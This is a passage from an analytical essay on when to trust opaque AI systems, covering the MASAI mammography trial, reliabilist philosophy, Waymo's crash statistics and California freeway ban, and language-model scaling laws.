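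KataGo's long list of wins would not have justified a large bet on it to beat every opponent. A gambler who staked his house on that in 2022 could have lost it to an amateur who had studied an adversarial program's games against KataGo. A deliberate search for weaknesses gives better grounds for such a bet, but after nine rounds of searching, a new adversary could still beat the resulting version. People who use KataGo as a practice partner risk only losing a game, so they don't need that much assurance.

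## AI that reads mammograms: trusting results without an explanation

Radiologists in many Swedish regions already work with neural networks that read mammograms. Like KataGo's network, these are opaque even to the engineers who trained them. Nobody tries to make them miss tumours, as researchers tried to make KataGo lose, but a missed cancer does far more harm than a lost game. Radiologists rely on the networks' results, and the best evidence about those results comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in south-west Sweden.

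### The Swedish trial

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. In most European screening programmes, two radiologists read each examination because the second finds some cancers that the first misses. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues tested an alternative in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. In the trial's AI group, a commercial network, Transpara 1.7.0, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 or higher, the program could also mark suspicious spots, which the radiologists looked at after reading the images without them. The radiologists decided whom to recall for further tests, but they were instructed to recall the riskiest 1% except for obvious false alarms. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without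 AI.

The scores separated the women well. Among the first 39,996 women in the AI group, screening found cancer in 244. Of these, 136 were among the 490 women in the riskiest band, and six were among the 30,464 with scores of 1 to 7. The radiologists also did 44% fewer readings. But these early figures could not include the cancers that screening had missed, and a radiologist reading alone, with a low score on the screen, might well miss some. Such cancers come to light later, for example when a woman notices a lump. Doctors call them interval cancers if they appear after a clear result and before the next screening.

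*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results for about 106,000 women. Screening found 80.5% of the known cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the group screened without AI. In both groups, 98.5% of the women without cancer got a clear result, so AI did not raise the rate of false alarms. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 without it).

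That last difference could easily be due to chance. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, and a second trial might well reverse the order. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept at most 20% more, so the AI procedure narrowly passed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", which is more than the trial established.

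The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% is statistically significant but easy to misread. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 of 420 known cancers in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the control group. The AI group therefore had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Because the women were randomly assigned, both groups should have started with about the same number of tumours. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been diagnosed after the two years of follow-up, and those women may have benefited from early treatment. Others might never have caused harm. Lång and colleagues raised this concern about cancers that have not spread into the surrounding tissue. The early analysis found 60 of these with AI and 38 without, but it also found more invasive cancers with AI, 184 compared with 165.

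The percentage of cancers caught also depends on how long researchers wait for missed ones to appear. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a study that followed British women for 39 months. The first radiologist to read each mammogram had caught 44% of the cancers, compared with 54% for Google's AI.

### What randomisation shows

A computer assigned each woman to a group at random after the radiographer had taken her images. With more than 50,000 women in each, the groups had nearly the same mix of ages, breast densities, family histories and any other causes that nobody had thought to measure. The radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read. If the groups' results then differ by more than chance can explain, the AI-supported procedure caused the difference. This conclusion doesn't depend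 on how the network produces its scores.

A study without randomisation gives weaker grounds for trusting the AI, even if it is much larger. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies, the largest of which covered 463,094 women in Germany. Radiologists in that study chose whether to use the AI. Those who did may have been more experienced or less rushed, and no analysis of the results can fully separate that from the effect of the AI. The non-randomised studies together found 22% more cancers with AI, with a narrow margin of error, but the reviewers still put more weight on the single Swedish trial.

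The MASAI trial tested the whole procedure, including 16 mostly experienced radiologists at one hospital, one make of scanner and one version of the software. It had no group in which the AI decided alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes that how well people and AI complement each other should count as one reason to trust their joint results. MASAI shows that radiologists with this AI did at least as well as radiologists without it, but not how much the radiologists and the AI each contributed.

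The trial also measured averages. A radiologist looking at one marked spot still doesn't know why the network marked it, and philosophers disagree about whether that matters.

### Opacity and reliability

The usual definition of opacity comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. According to Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025), Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that bear on whether its result is justified. Humphreys contrasted computations with mathematical proofs, which a mathematician can go through step by step. He thought computations were opaque because of their speed, since a person could in principle examine every step of one that ran slowly enough.

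By this definition Deep Blue was opaque too, because nobody could go through all the positions behind a move. But a person who examined one of those positions would find something they could understand, such as a count of pieces. Speed is only part of why a learned network is opaque. Someone who went through a mammography network's calculations one at a time would find a series of multiplications and might still not understand why the image looked suspicious.

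Reliabilism offers a way to justify trusting a result without knowing the steps that produced it. The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued in 1979 that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually yields true beliefs. Most people trust their eyesight on this basis without knowing any optics. In 2018 Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied the idea to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) extends it to medicine and quotes the original definition, under which the next results of a reliable system are more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable system that has so far been lucky. That is surely right, but the definition doesn't specify how much more likely, or whether the difference is enough for a hospital to rely on the system.

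Most of the work therefore falls to the grounds for calling a system reliable. Durán and Formanek listed four:

- developers have compared the results with known solutions and with experimental data;
- they have checked that the results don't depend on some accidental feature of the model;
- similar methods have a history of success;
- experts have judged the system sound.

In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) widens these grounds and regroups them into three: technical performance, how well the system incorporates scientific knowledge of its subject, and scrutiny by other people through debate and attempts to replicate the results. He adds that reliability is a tendency to give true results over an appropriate range of cases, which is more than a track record.

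To show why accuracy isn't enough, Durán uses a network that two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, built in 2016. It used about 1,850 identity photographs to tell convicted or wanted men from others, with roughly 95% accuracy. When the researchers shuffled the labels at random, accuracy fell to 48%, so the network had found a real pattern in the photographs. Durán argues that nobody could justifiably believe on this basis that a man was a criminal, because the network had no connection with anything known about crime. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West proposed a simpler fault. The two sets of photographs came from different sources, and the network may have learned to recognise a slight smile. If so, a plain reliabilist can reject the network too, since it would fail on photographs that all came from one source. But suspecting the source of the photographs requires some knowledge of faces, photography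 and crime, which is the kind of knowledge that Durán's second group of grounds supplies.

Humphreys raised a different objection, that one outrageous error could be reason enough to stop calling a system reliable, even if its success rate hardly changes. For example, a face-recognition program might nearly always name the right suspect but once pick out someone who is obviously innocent. Durán replied that such an error occurs because one of the grounds for trust was missing or faulty. In 1996 the Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch because engineers had reused software from Ariane 4 without checking that it could store the new rocket's higher velocities. The software's good record on Ariane 4 was no evidence that it could handle those values, and a formal check would have caught the fault. Durán's reply works well for readable code, but such a check may be impossible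 for a neural network, and a sufficiently rare failure may not show up even among 100,000 women.

### London against Rudin

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that doctors already accept opacity of this kind. They prescribed aspirin for pain for some seventy years before anyone explained how it worked, and they still don't know exactly why lithium steadies the mood of people with bipolar disorder. London thinks careful tests of what happens to patients should count for more than a plausible mechanism, because medical theories are so often incomplete or wrong. A trial reported in 1989 supports his view. Doctors had been giving heart-attack survivors certain drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which are a warning sign of sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but more than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on a placebo. Even for an accurate program, London wants evidence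 for each use and limits on using it for anything else.

The comparison with drugs is only partly fair, because aspirin is always the same molecule. A network changes when its maker releases a new version, and its input changes when a hospital buys a new scanner. Ciurescu and colleagues note that a test of Transpara 1.7.0 does not support claims about Transpara in general.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued the opposite, also in 2019. She said that where a mistake could ruin someone's life, people should use models they can read, such as a short list of rules or a sum of points. She distrusted the common alternative, in which a second program is built to explain the first. An explanation that always matched the original model could replace it. One that matches only 90% of the time is wrong about the other 10%, and the doctor doesn't know which cases those are.

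Durán and Jongsma make a similar argument against explanatory programs, which they say are as opaque as the systems they explain. They conclude that hospitals should look for reliability instead of transparency. But this argument doesn't apply to Rudin's proposal, which uses no second program. Their only objection to it is that insisting on readable models may defeat the purpose of using AI. That depends on the task. Rudin pointed to cases where the data form a table with meaningful columns, such as age or number of previous arrests, and a few readable rules did as well as an opaque model. A single pixel in an X-ray has no such meaning. Her group has since built a network that judges a lump in a mammogram by comparing it with stored examples, but judging a lump that someone has already located is easier than searching a whole breast for one. No randomised trial has yet shown that a readable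 model screens as well as an opaque one.

Kathleen Creel distinguished three things a person might want to see in a system: the general rule it follows, the way its code carries out that rule, and what happened in a particular run. Engineers can read the code of a mammography network but not the general rule it learned in training. They can still keep good records of each run, which can help a hospital notice failures. Lång and colleagues report that the AI failed to score 306 examinations in the early analysis, and a hospital that didn't record such failures might mistake a missing score for a low one.

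Emily Sullivan argued that a model's opacity does little by itself to stop people from using it to understand something. She thought weak evidence linking the model to its subject was a larger obstacle. That link is strong for Transpara, because radiologists know how tumours show up in X-rays and biopsies provided the labels for the more than 10,000 cancers used to develop it. No comparable evidence links the shape of a face to crime. Sullivan was writing about understanding, not about when to rely on a result, but such weak evidence is also a reason to distrust a model's good score.

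### The patients with asthma

Rudin's side has a famous example, which Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. In the 1990s, researchers trained several programs to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But another program, trained on the same patients, produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk. The pattern was real because hospitals had been sending pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that sent them home because of their low risk would have deprived them of the treatment that lowered it.

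The researchers decided not to use the neural network. They could have corrected it for asthma, but they didn't know what similar patterns it had learned. By 2015, Caruana and his colleagues had a readable model that was about as accurate as the best opaque ones, and doctors could find the part about asthma and change it.

More of the usual testing would not have helped, because new records from the same hospitals would have contained the same pattern. The program reliably predicted who would die under existing care, but not who could safely stay at home, which was what the hospital needed to know. Durán understates this problem in writing that the predictions were statistically accurate and that doctors saw the system as unreliable because they assumed it compared patients who received the same care. Reading the rule revealed the problem without harming anyone, whereas a randomised trial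 of the program in use would have revealed it through the deaths of patients with asthma.

MASAI largely avoids this problem because it compared what happened to women when radiologists used the scores with what happened when they did not. In the AI group, at least one radiologist still read every examination.

### One woman, many track records

Reliabilism has its own difficulty, which philosophers call the generality problem. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman gave the best-known statement of it in 1998. A reliabilist justifies a belief by the success rate of the process that produced it, but each belief comes from a single event that belongs to many classes. The reading of one woman's mammogram belongs among all the network's readings, among its readings from one scanner, and among its readings from that scanner for women with dense breasts. Each class can have a different success rate.

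Suppose a network reads the mammograms of 1,000 women with cancer and finds 900 of the cancers, or 90%. It finds 840 of the 900 cancers imaged on scanner A, or 93%, and 60 of the 100 imaged on scanner B, or 60%. Of the women imaged on scanner B, 40 have dense breasts, and the network finds 12 of their cancers, or 30%. For a woman with cancer and dense breasts who is imaged on scanner B, the chance that the network finds the cancer is 90%, 60% or 30%, depending on whether she is grouped with all the women, those imaged on scanner B, or those on scanner B with dense breasts. All three figures are correct. The narrowest group contains only her, and its success rate is either 0 or 100%, but nobody can tell which without already knowing whether the network found her cancer.

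*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested one commercial program on 22,673 past mammograms from Switzerland, 130 of them from women with cancer. With a single threshold for raising an alarm, the program flagged 83.8% of the cancers overall, but 90.5% on Siemens and GE scanners and only 65.7% (23 of 35) on Philips scanners. It tended to give Philips images lower scores, so fewer of them reached the threshold. A separate threshold for Philips raised the number flagged to 27, while radiologists had found 33 at screening. An executive of the company said the training images had come mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. MASAI used a different program and only GE scanners, so its results don't show how that program would perform on Philips scanners.

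The class can change suddenly. Ciurescu and colleagues describe a British programme in which the maker's recommended threshold would have recalled 48% of the women. Local adjustment cut this to 13%, but a software upgrade on the scanners then roughly tripled the number of recalls, so each version needed its own threshold. Checking demographic groups isn't enough either. The study of Google's system found no systematic differences between them, but the scores shifted when the researchers connected the system to live screening services, and they had to reset the threshold.

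A program's results elsewhere can mislead a hospital that relies on them. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program made by Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic had reported that the program would rank a patient with sepsis as higher risk than one without it 76% to 83% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on more than 38,000 admissions at the University of Michigan's hospital and found that the figure was 63%. The program missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, while raising alarms for 18% of all admissions. Epic later revised it.

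Durán accepts that a system may be reliable in one place and not in another, but he gives no general rule for choosing the class of cases in which to measure reliability. A sensible practice is to use the narrowest class that is likely to matter and has enough cases for a useful estimate, but narrower classes contain fewer cases. With only 35 cancers on Philips scanners, the true rate could plausibly lie between 48% and 81%.

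Judging what is likely to matter also takes some understanding of the system. Someone who knows how a mercury thermometer works knows that the day of the week and the colour of the wall don't affect its reading, and doesn't need a separate track record for each. Nobody can look at the weights of a mammography network and rule out that its results depend on the make of the scanner, the scanner's software version or the way a radiographer positions the breast. Reliabilists are right that one can be justified in trusting a result without an explanation, but the lack of one makes it harder to know how far a track record extends, so hospitals have to do more testing on their own patients and machines.

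### Believing a result and acting on it

A doctor may be justified in believing a result but not in acting on it. Durán and Jongsma give the example of a program that detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, to be safe. Another waits for the first symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both believe the program's result but disagree about which risk is worse. Similarly, a program that ranks cancer treatments by how long patients live may rank them all correctly, and a patient who cares more about avoiding pain can still reasonably choose a lower-ranked treatment.

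They treat a justified belief as necessary for action but not sufficient. In screening, the belief that justifies a recall is that the risk of cancer is high enough to be worth another test and some anxious days. In the early MASAI analysis, 28% of the women whom radiologists recalled from the AI group had cancer. A radiologist who believed that each of them had cancer would have been wrong more than two times out of three, but was still right to recall them. A risk of 28% would not justify surgery, and even in the riskiest band, where 72% of the recalled women had cancer, doctors confirm the diagnosis with a biopsy first.

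At the low end of the scale, an action may be doubtful even when the belief behind it is almost certain. Radiologists found cancer in only six of the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, so the belief that such a woman is healthy will almost always be right. A hospital could act on that belief and let the AI clear those examinations alone. At the 50 examinations an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, this would have saved about 600 hours of a radiologist's time, but the six women with cancer would have been told that their results were clear.

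## Driverless cars: how many miles are enough

Screening in the Swedish trial found about six cancers per thousand women, so researchers could measure the AI's effect within a few years. Road deaths are much rarer. In 2013 Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles and 32,719 people died in crashes, about one for every 92 million miles. Ten driverless taxis that were five times as deadly as human drivers would probably run for years without killing anyone.

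### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a device fails with the same probability p on every trial, whatever happened on the others. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, the chance of 300 successes in a row is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. If a device passes 300 trials in a row, we can rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, because a device that bad would pass all 300 less than 5% of the time.

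For n trials, the limit is the value of p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. As with a number that passes the Miller–Rabin test, the probability that the failure rate is below 3/n also depends on how common bad devices were to begin with, so the rule doesn't establish that this probability is 95%.

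In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock treated each mile as a trial. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars kill no more than 1.09 people per 100 million miles, the American average in 2013, the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need 12.5 years to drive that far. Injuries are more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that driverless cars cause injuries no more often than that.

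These are the smallest possible numbers, because they assume nothing goes wrong. If the cars were 20% less deadly than human drivers, it would take about 5 billion miles to show that they were better at all. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates like this rest on an approximation that is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. For a car that is 80% less deadly, the same formula gives only 78 million miles, which can't be right, since even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. An exact calculation gives 435 million miles for a fleet with one death and 578 million for a fleet with two.

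Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. They recommended other kinds of evidence, such as simulation, and warned that some uncertainty would remain even then.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, cars operated by Waymo, a taxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. That is almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation, but Waymo covered it by running a taxi service, so the evidence that might have justified releasing the cars came after their release.

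Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured someone than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 180 instead of 1,020. It counts every such crash that involved one of its moving cars, whoever was at fault.

The human figure starts from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo raises the human crash rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that federal researchers estimate are never reported to the police. It also gives more weight to the parts of a city where its cars drive most. For example, if people have six injury crashes per million miles in a city centre and two in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving in the centre, their average is three. If driverless taxis do three quarters of their driving in the centre, they should be compared with a human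 average of five. Taxis with three crashes per million miles would match the unweighted human average but have 40% fewer crashes than the weighted one.

With about 180 crashes, luck could shift the reduction by only two or three percentage points. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it publishes the data, and outsiders have found a similar pattern. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research body, studied crashes serious enough to report to the police over about 50 million driverless miles. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports 68% fewer of these crashes overall, although the driverless cars did worse than people in Austin.

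The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A city that wants to know whether driverless taxis have made its streets safer should compare them with that average. A passenger choosing between a driverless taxi and a sober driver in a new car needs the average for sober drivers in new cars, which Waymo can't calculate because nobody records how many miles sober people drive. The nearest substitute is a study of insurance claims that Waymo cites, which found that over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 90% fewer injury claims than recent models driven by people.

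Waymo's staff also advise the cars remotely in unusual situations. As with the radiologists in Sweden, the record therefore reflects the combined performance of the software and the people working with it.

### Deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths, because its cars haven't driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference. Reyes (2026), in *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, a page by a Texas injury lawyer, lists three fatal crashes involving its cars up to August 2026:

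- In January 2025 a Waymo was one of several vehicles in a collision in San Francisco. Early reports did not blame it.
- In September 2025 a motorcycle hit the back corner of a Waymo that was slowing to turn in Tempe, Arizona. A second vehicle then struck the rider, and police later identified its driver in connection with a hit-and-run charge.
- In August 2026 an SUV in Dallas hit a pedestrian and threw him into the path of an empty Waymo, which touched him at about 5 miles an hour.

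The accounts of Tempe and Dallas come partly from Waymo's own reports, and Reyes stresses that nobody has made a final decision about who was at fault. In less serious crashes, other people have usually been blamed. Boing Boing (2025) cites a local investigation of 71 crashes in the Phoenix area, in which police cleared the Waymo 87% of the time. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* reviewed 45 serious crashes, and the clearest case against the company involved a wheel that came off.

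Two of the fatal crashes happened within the 271.3 million miles, which is consistent with any true rate from about 0.1 to 2.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The national average is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so Waymo's cars could be anywhere from about a tenth as deadly as human drivers to more than twice as deadly. The comparison is rough, because the national figure includes country roads and freeways. If courts eventually find that Waymo caused none of the deaths, the rule of three would put the rate of deaths it causes at no more than about 1.1 per 100 million miles. The fair human benchmark would then be lower too, because it would have to leave out deaths that drivers did not cause.

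Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone provide better evidence. Waymo counts about three, where it would expect 58 from human drivers. Deaths and serious injuries often come from the same kinds of crash, so this is a good reason to think the cars also prevent deaths. The comparison doesn't measure how many deaths they prevent, because the two fatal crashes may account for most of the three.

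### The freeway ban

Waymo began taking passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. In May 2026 it suspended these rides after several cars drove into sections closed for construction. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that a federal recall in June described more than a dozen such cases. Holt (2026) reports in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that the cars were returning to freeways by late July.

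The fault came back, and the company recorded eleven more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. On 5 November three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day a car on Interstate 280 tried to get round highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes the department as calling their freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety", because the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere else but kept its taxis running on city streets. It said the construction-zone incidents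 had caused no collisions or injuries.

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, which cover all 4,488 of its cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One concerns closed freeway lanes, and at the end of the month Waymo still had no remedy except to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerns officers who direct traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something came between the car and the officer. Waymo had already updated the software for this second recall.

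Nobody could have learned of the freeway problem from the 82% figure. It covers only city streets, because Waymo's cars had driven too few freeway miles for a comparison. It also counts only crashes that hurt someone, so when a car speeds past a road crew without touching anyone, those miles are recorded as safe.

### New roads and new software

The rule of three assumes that every trial has the same chance of failure and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. For driverless cars, the first assumption requires future miles to resemble past ones. Waymo points out that it hardly ever snows in the cities in its analysis, so a hundred times as many miles there would reveal little about driving in snow. The previous section described the same generality problem with scanners.

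Driverless cars that run the same software are also likely to make the same mistake, as the three on Route 101 did. When a person misreads a row of cones, the next driver may well read it correctly. A situation that had never come up in 271 million miles could cause many driverless cars to fail at once. For example, road crews across a whole state might put up a new kind of barrier in the same week.

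Relying on a track record also assumes that the system stays the same, but Waymo keeps changing its software. Its analysis combines crashes from every version since the service began, because each version alone would have too few. Quartz (2026) puts the fleet's total up to March at over 220 million miles, so the fleet was adding roughly 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, a single version would have to run for well over a year without a death to reach RAND's 275 million miles.

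Even injury crashes would be slow to show that an update had made the cars more dangerous. At the average rate so far, a new version would have three or four injury crashes in its first 5 million miles. If the update had doubled the risk, it would have about seven, which the company would find hard to tell from bad luck. An update may also fail to do what its makers intended. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that federal investigators are looking into Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses. Most of the violations came after the company had installed software meant to prevent them.

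### Safety cases

Since miles alone can't settle these questions, developers also write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. It starts from a general claim, divides it into narrower ones and gives evidence for each. To argue that a car won't drive into a closed lane, for example, developers might claim that its sensors can pick out cones at night, that its software treats a line of cones as a barrier, and that the car stops and asks for help when it can't tell whether a lane is closed. They could support the first claim with tests on a private track and the others with simulations and supervised drives. A critic can then dispute any one of these claims, which is harder to do with a total of miles.

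To deal with unfamiliar situations, a safety case must also state where its argument applies, such as on which roads and in what weather, and the developer must keep the cars out of all other conditions. To deal with updates, Waymo says it tests each new version against fixed criteria before releasing it.

Waymo reconstructed human drivers' fatal crashes around Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of a driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging but one-sided. Driverless cars will avoid many of the crashes that people cause by drinking or speeding, but a collection of human crashes contains few of the mistakes that only software would make.

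In November, Waymo's mistake was in the evidence that its repair had worked. It had known about construction zones since May at the latest, so it hadn't overlooked the hazard. By its own account it approves every version before release, so it presumably judged that the cars were ready to return to freeways. A safety case can also fail because of an overlooked hazard, just as KataGo's developers could never be sure that they had trained it against every kind of attack.

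### Risks that bystanders did not accept

Passengers choose to ride in a driverless taxi, but nearby cyclists and road workers never agreed to take part and can do little to avoid the risk.

One view is that fewer expected injuries are enough to justify the cars. Bystanders haven't agreed to the risk from driverless cars, but they never agreed to the risk from human drivers either, and cyclists are safer if driverless cars replace some of those drivers. Delay also harms people whom safer cars would have protected. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* argues that cars in wide use would cover more miles and improve faster. Waymo cites a RAND study in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much better ones.

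The opposing view is that fewer deaths overall don't justify the risk to each person who bears it. Suppose driverless cars cut a city's road deaths from 100 a year to 60, but deaths among road workers rise from 2 to 10. The workers could fairly complain that others had gained safety at their expense, and pointing to the 40 lives saved would not answer that complaint. A good average also doesn't excuse an avoidable fault, just as a surgeon with the best results in the country still has to check which leg she is about to operate on.

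For city streets, the two views lead to much the same conclusion. Waymo's cars had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had, 86% fewer that injured cyclists and 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists, so none of these groups seems to have been put at greater risk to make the others safer. Nobody has comparable figures for road crews on freeways. The first view might still support freeway driving if total injuries were likely to fall, but on the second view the company would first have to show that the crews were no worse off. The second view is more convincing here, because Waymo knew about the danger to the crews and could remove it by keeping its cars off freeways.

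### What a maker has to foresee

The law has long dealt with people who could foresee a kind of harm but not the way it would happen. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, which the House of Lords decided in 1963, workmen in Edinburgh had left a manhole open and surrounded it with paraffin lamps. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The judges held the workmen's employer liable because anyone could have expected a child to burn himself on a lamp, even though the explosion itself was unforeseeable.

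By the same reasoning, a company needn't have predicted which car would enter which road closure. Before the first incidents, Waymo might have argued that this kind of error was unforeseeable, though not very convincingly, since roadworks are common. It could not argue this after its recall in June.

A new European Union directive on product liability relies even less on what the maker foresaw. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software, including AI. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or the law requires. Courts must consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects the product. According to the preamble, a maker who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour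 should remain liable for the harm it causes.

The maker has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone, not just its own engineers, to discover the defect. Member states can restrict this defence. A maker that still controls the software can't escape liability by showing that a later update introduced the defect. If the technology is so complex that the injured person would find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its link to the damage, a court can presume what she has shown to be likely. Without that rule, a maker could benefit from making a product that is hard to understand.

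Liability mostly compensates people after they have been hurt, whereas a regulator can act earlier. Kalra and Paddock recommended rules that start with limited trials and change as evidence comes in. California's order fits that description because it allows the cars on the streets where they have a good record and bars them from the freeways where they don't. It will stay in force until Waymo shows that it has corrected the fault. The department has not published a numerical standard, but the rule of three gives an idea of what one might require. To show with 95% confidence that its cars wrongly enter fewer than one in 1,000 freeway closures, Waymo would have to drive them past about 3,000 closures, as varied as the real ones, without a mistake. It can do this without putting road crews at risk because it is still testing on freeways with trained drivers at the wheel.

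## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: tests that passed and behaviour that failed

Waymo had to put cars on the road to find out how often they would crash. Developers of language models, the trained neural networks behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, can forecast one measure of a model's performance before they finish training it. These forecasts have been very accurate, but developers can learn little from them about how the model will behave toward its users.

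### Pretraining loss

A language model assigns a probability to every token, which is a word or part of a word, that could come next in a text. Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens that actually come next get higher probabilities. The error on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If p is 50%, the error is 0.69, and if p is 10%, it is 2.30. The loss is the average error over a long text. For these two tokens, the average is 1.50. Some developers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Here it is about 4.5, roughly what it would be if the model gave equal probability to four or five tokens each time.

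Loss falls in a regular way as developers use more computing power, following a formula called a scaling law. In the simplest version, loss is proportional to C^−f, where C is the amount of computing power. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the published values of f and finds that nearly all are close to 0.05. At f = 0.05, ten times as much computing power cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much.

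Suppose a developer trains three small models with 1, 10 and 100 units of computing and gets losses of 4.00, 3.57 and 3.18. Extending the curve to a million units predicts a loss of 2.00. A more careful formula adds a constant, because no model can predict text perfectly. If a story reports the result of a coin toss, even the best possible model can only give heads and tails a 50% chance each.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a very accurate forecast of GPT-4's final loss on a collection of the company's own code that was not in the training data. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after training began, without looking at any partial results, by fitting a curve to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4.

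Such forecasts take skill. Engineers have to choose many settings for a training run, such as how far to adjust the weights at each step, and small models are very sensitive to them. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million weights. They could see no law when they tried only four combinations of settings at each size. With 64 combinations they found an imprecise law, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one.

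### From loss to abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) argues that a developer can predict a model's average performance but not its specific abilities. It compares this to the weather, where a season's average temperature is easier to forecast than the temperature on one day. Its clearest example is three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, a version with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

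Scoring can account for part of such a jump. Suppose an answer has three digits and the model has the same chance of getting each one right. If that chance rises from 20% to 43% and then to 93%, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 0.8% to 8% and then to 80%. Someone tracking single digits could have anticipated the jump. But Lourie and colleagues note that better measures remove only some of the irregularity, and that in an earlier survey as few as 39% of tasks improved reliably with scale.

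While GPT-4 was still training, OpenAI predicted how often the model would solve short programming problems. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. The method works only for problems that every smaller model can solve at least occasionally, so it can't predict when a model will first do something that no smaller model could do. In another task, models had to judge whether someone was wise to take a bet, regardless of whether the bet paid off. Among earlier models, larger ones did worse at this, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

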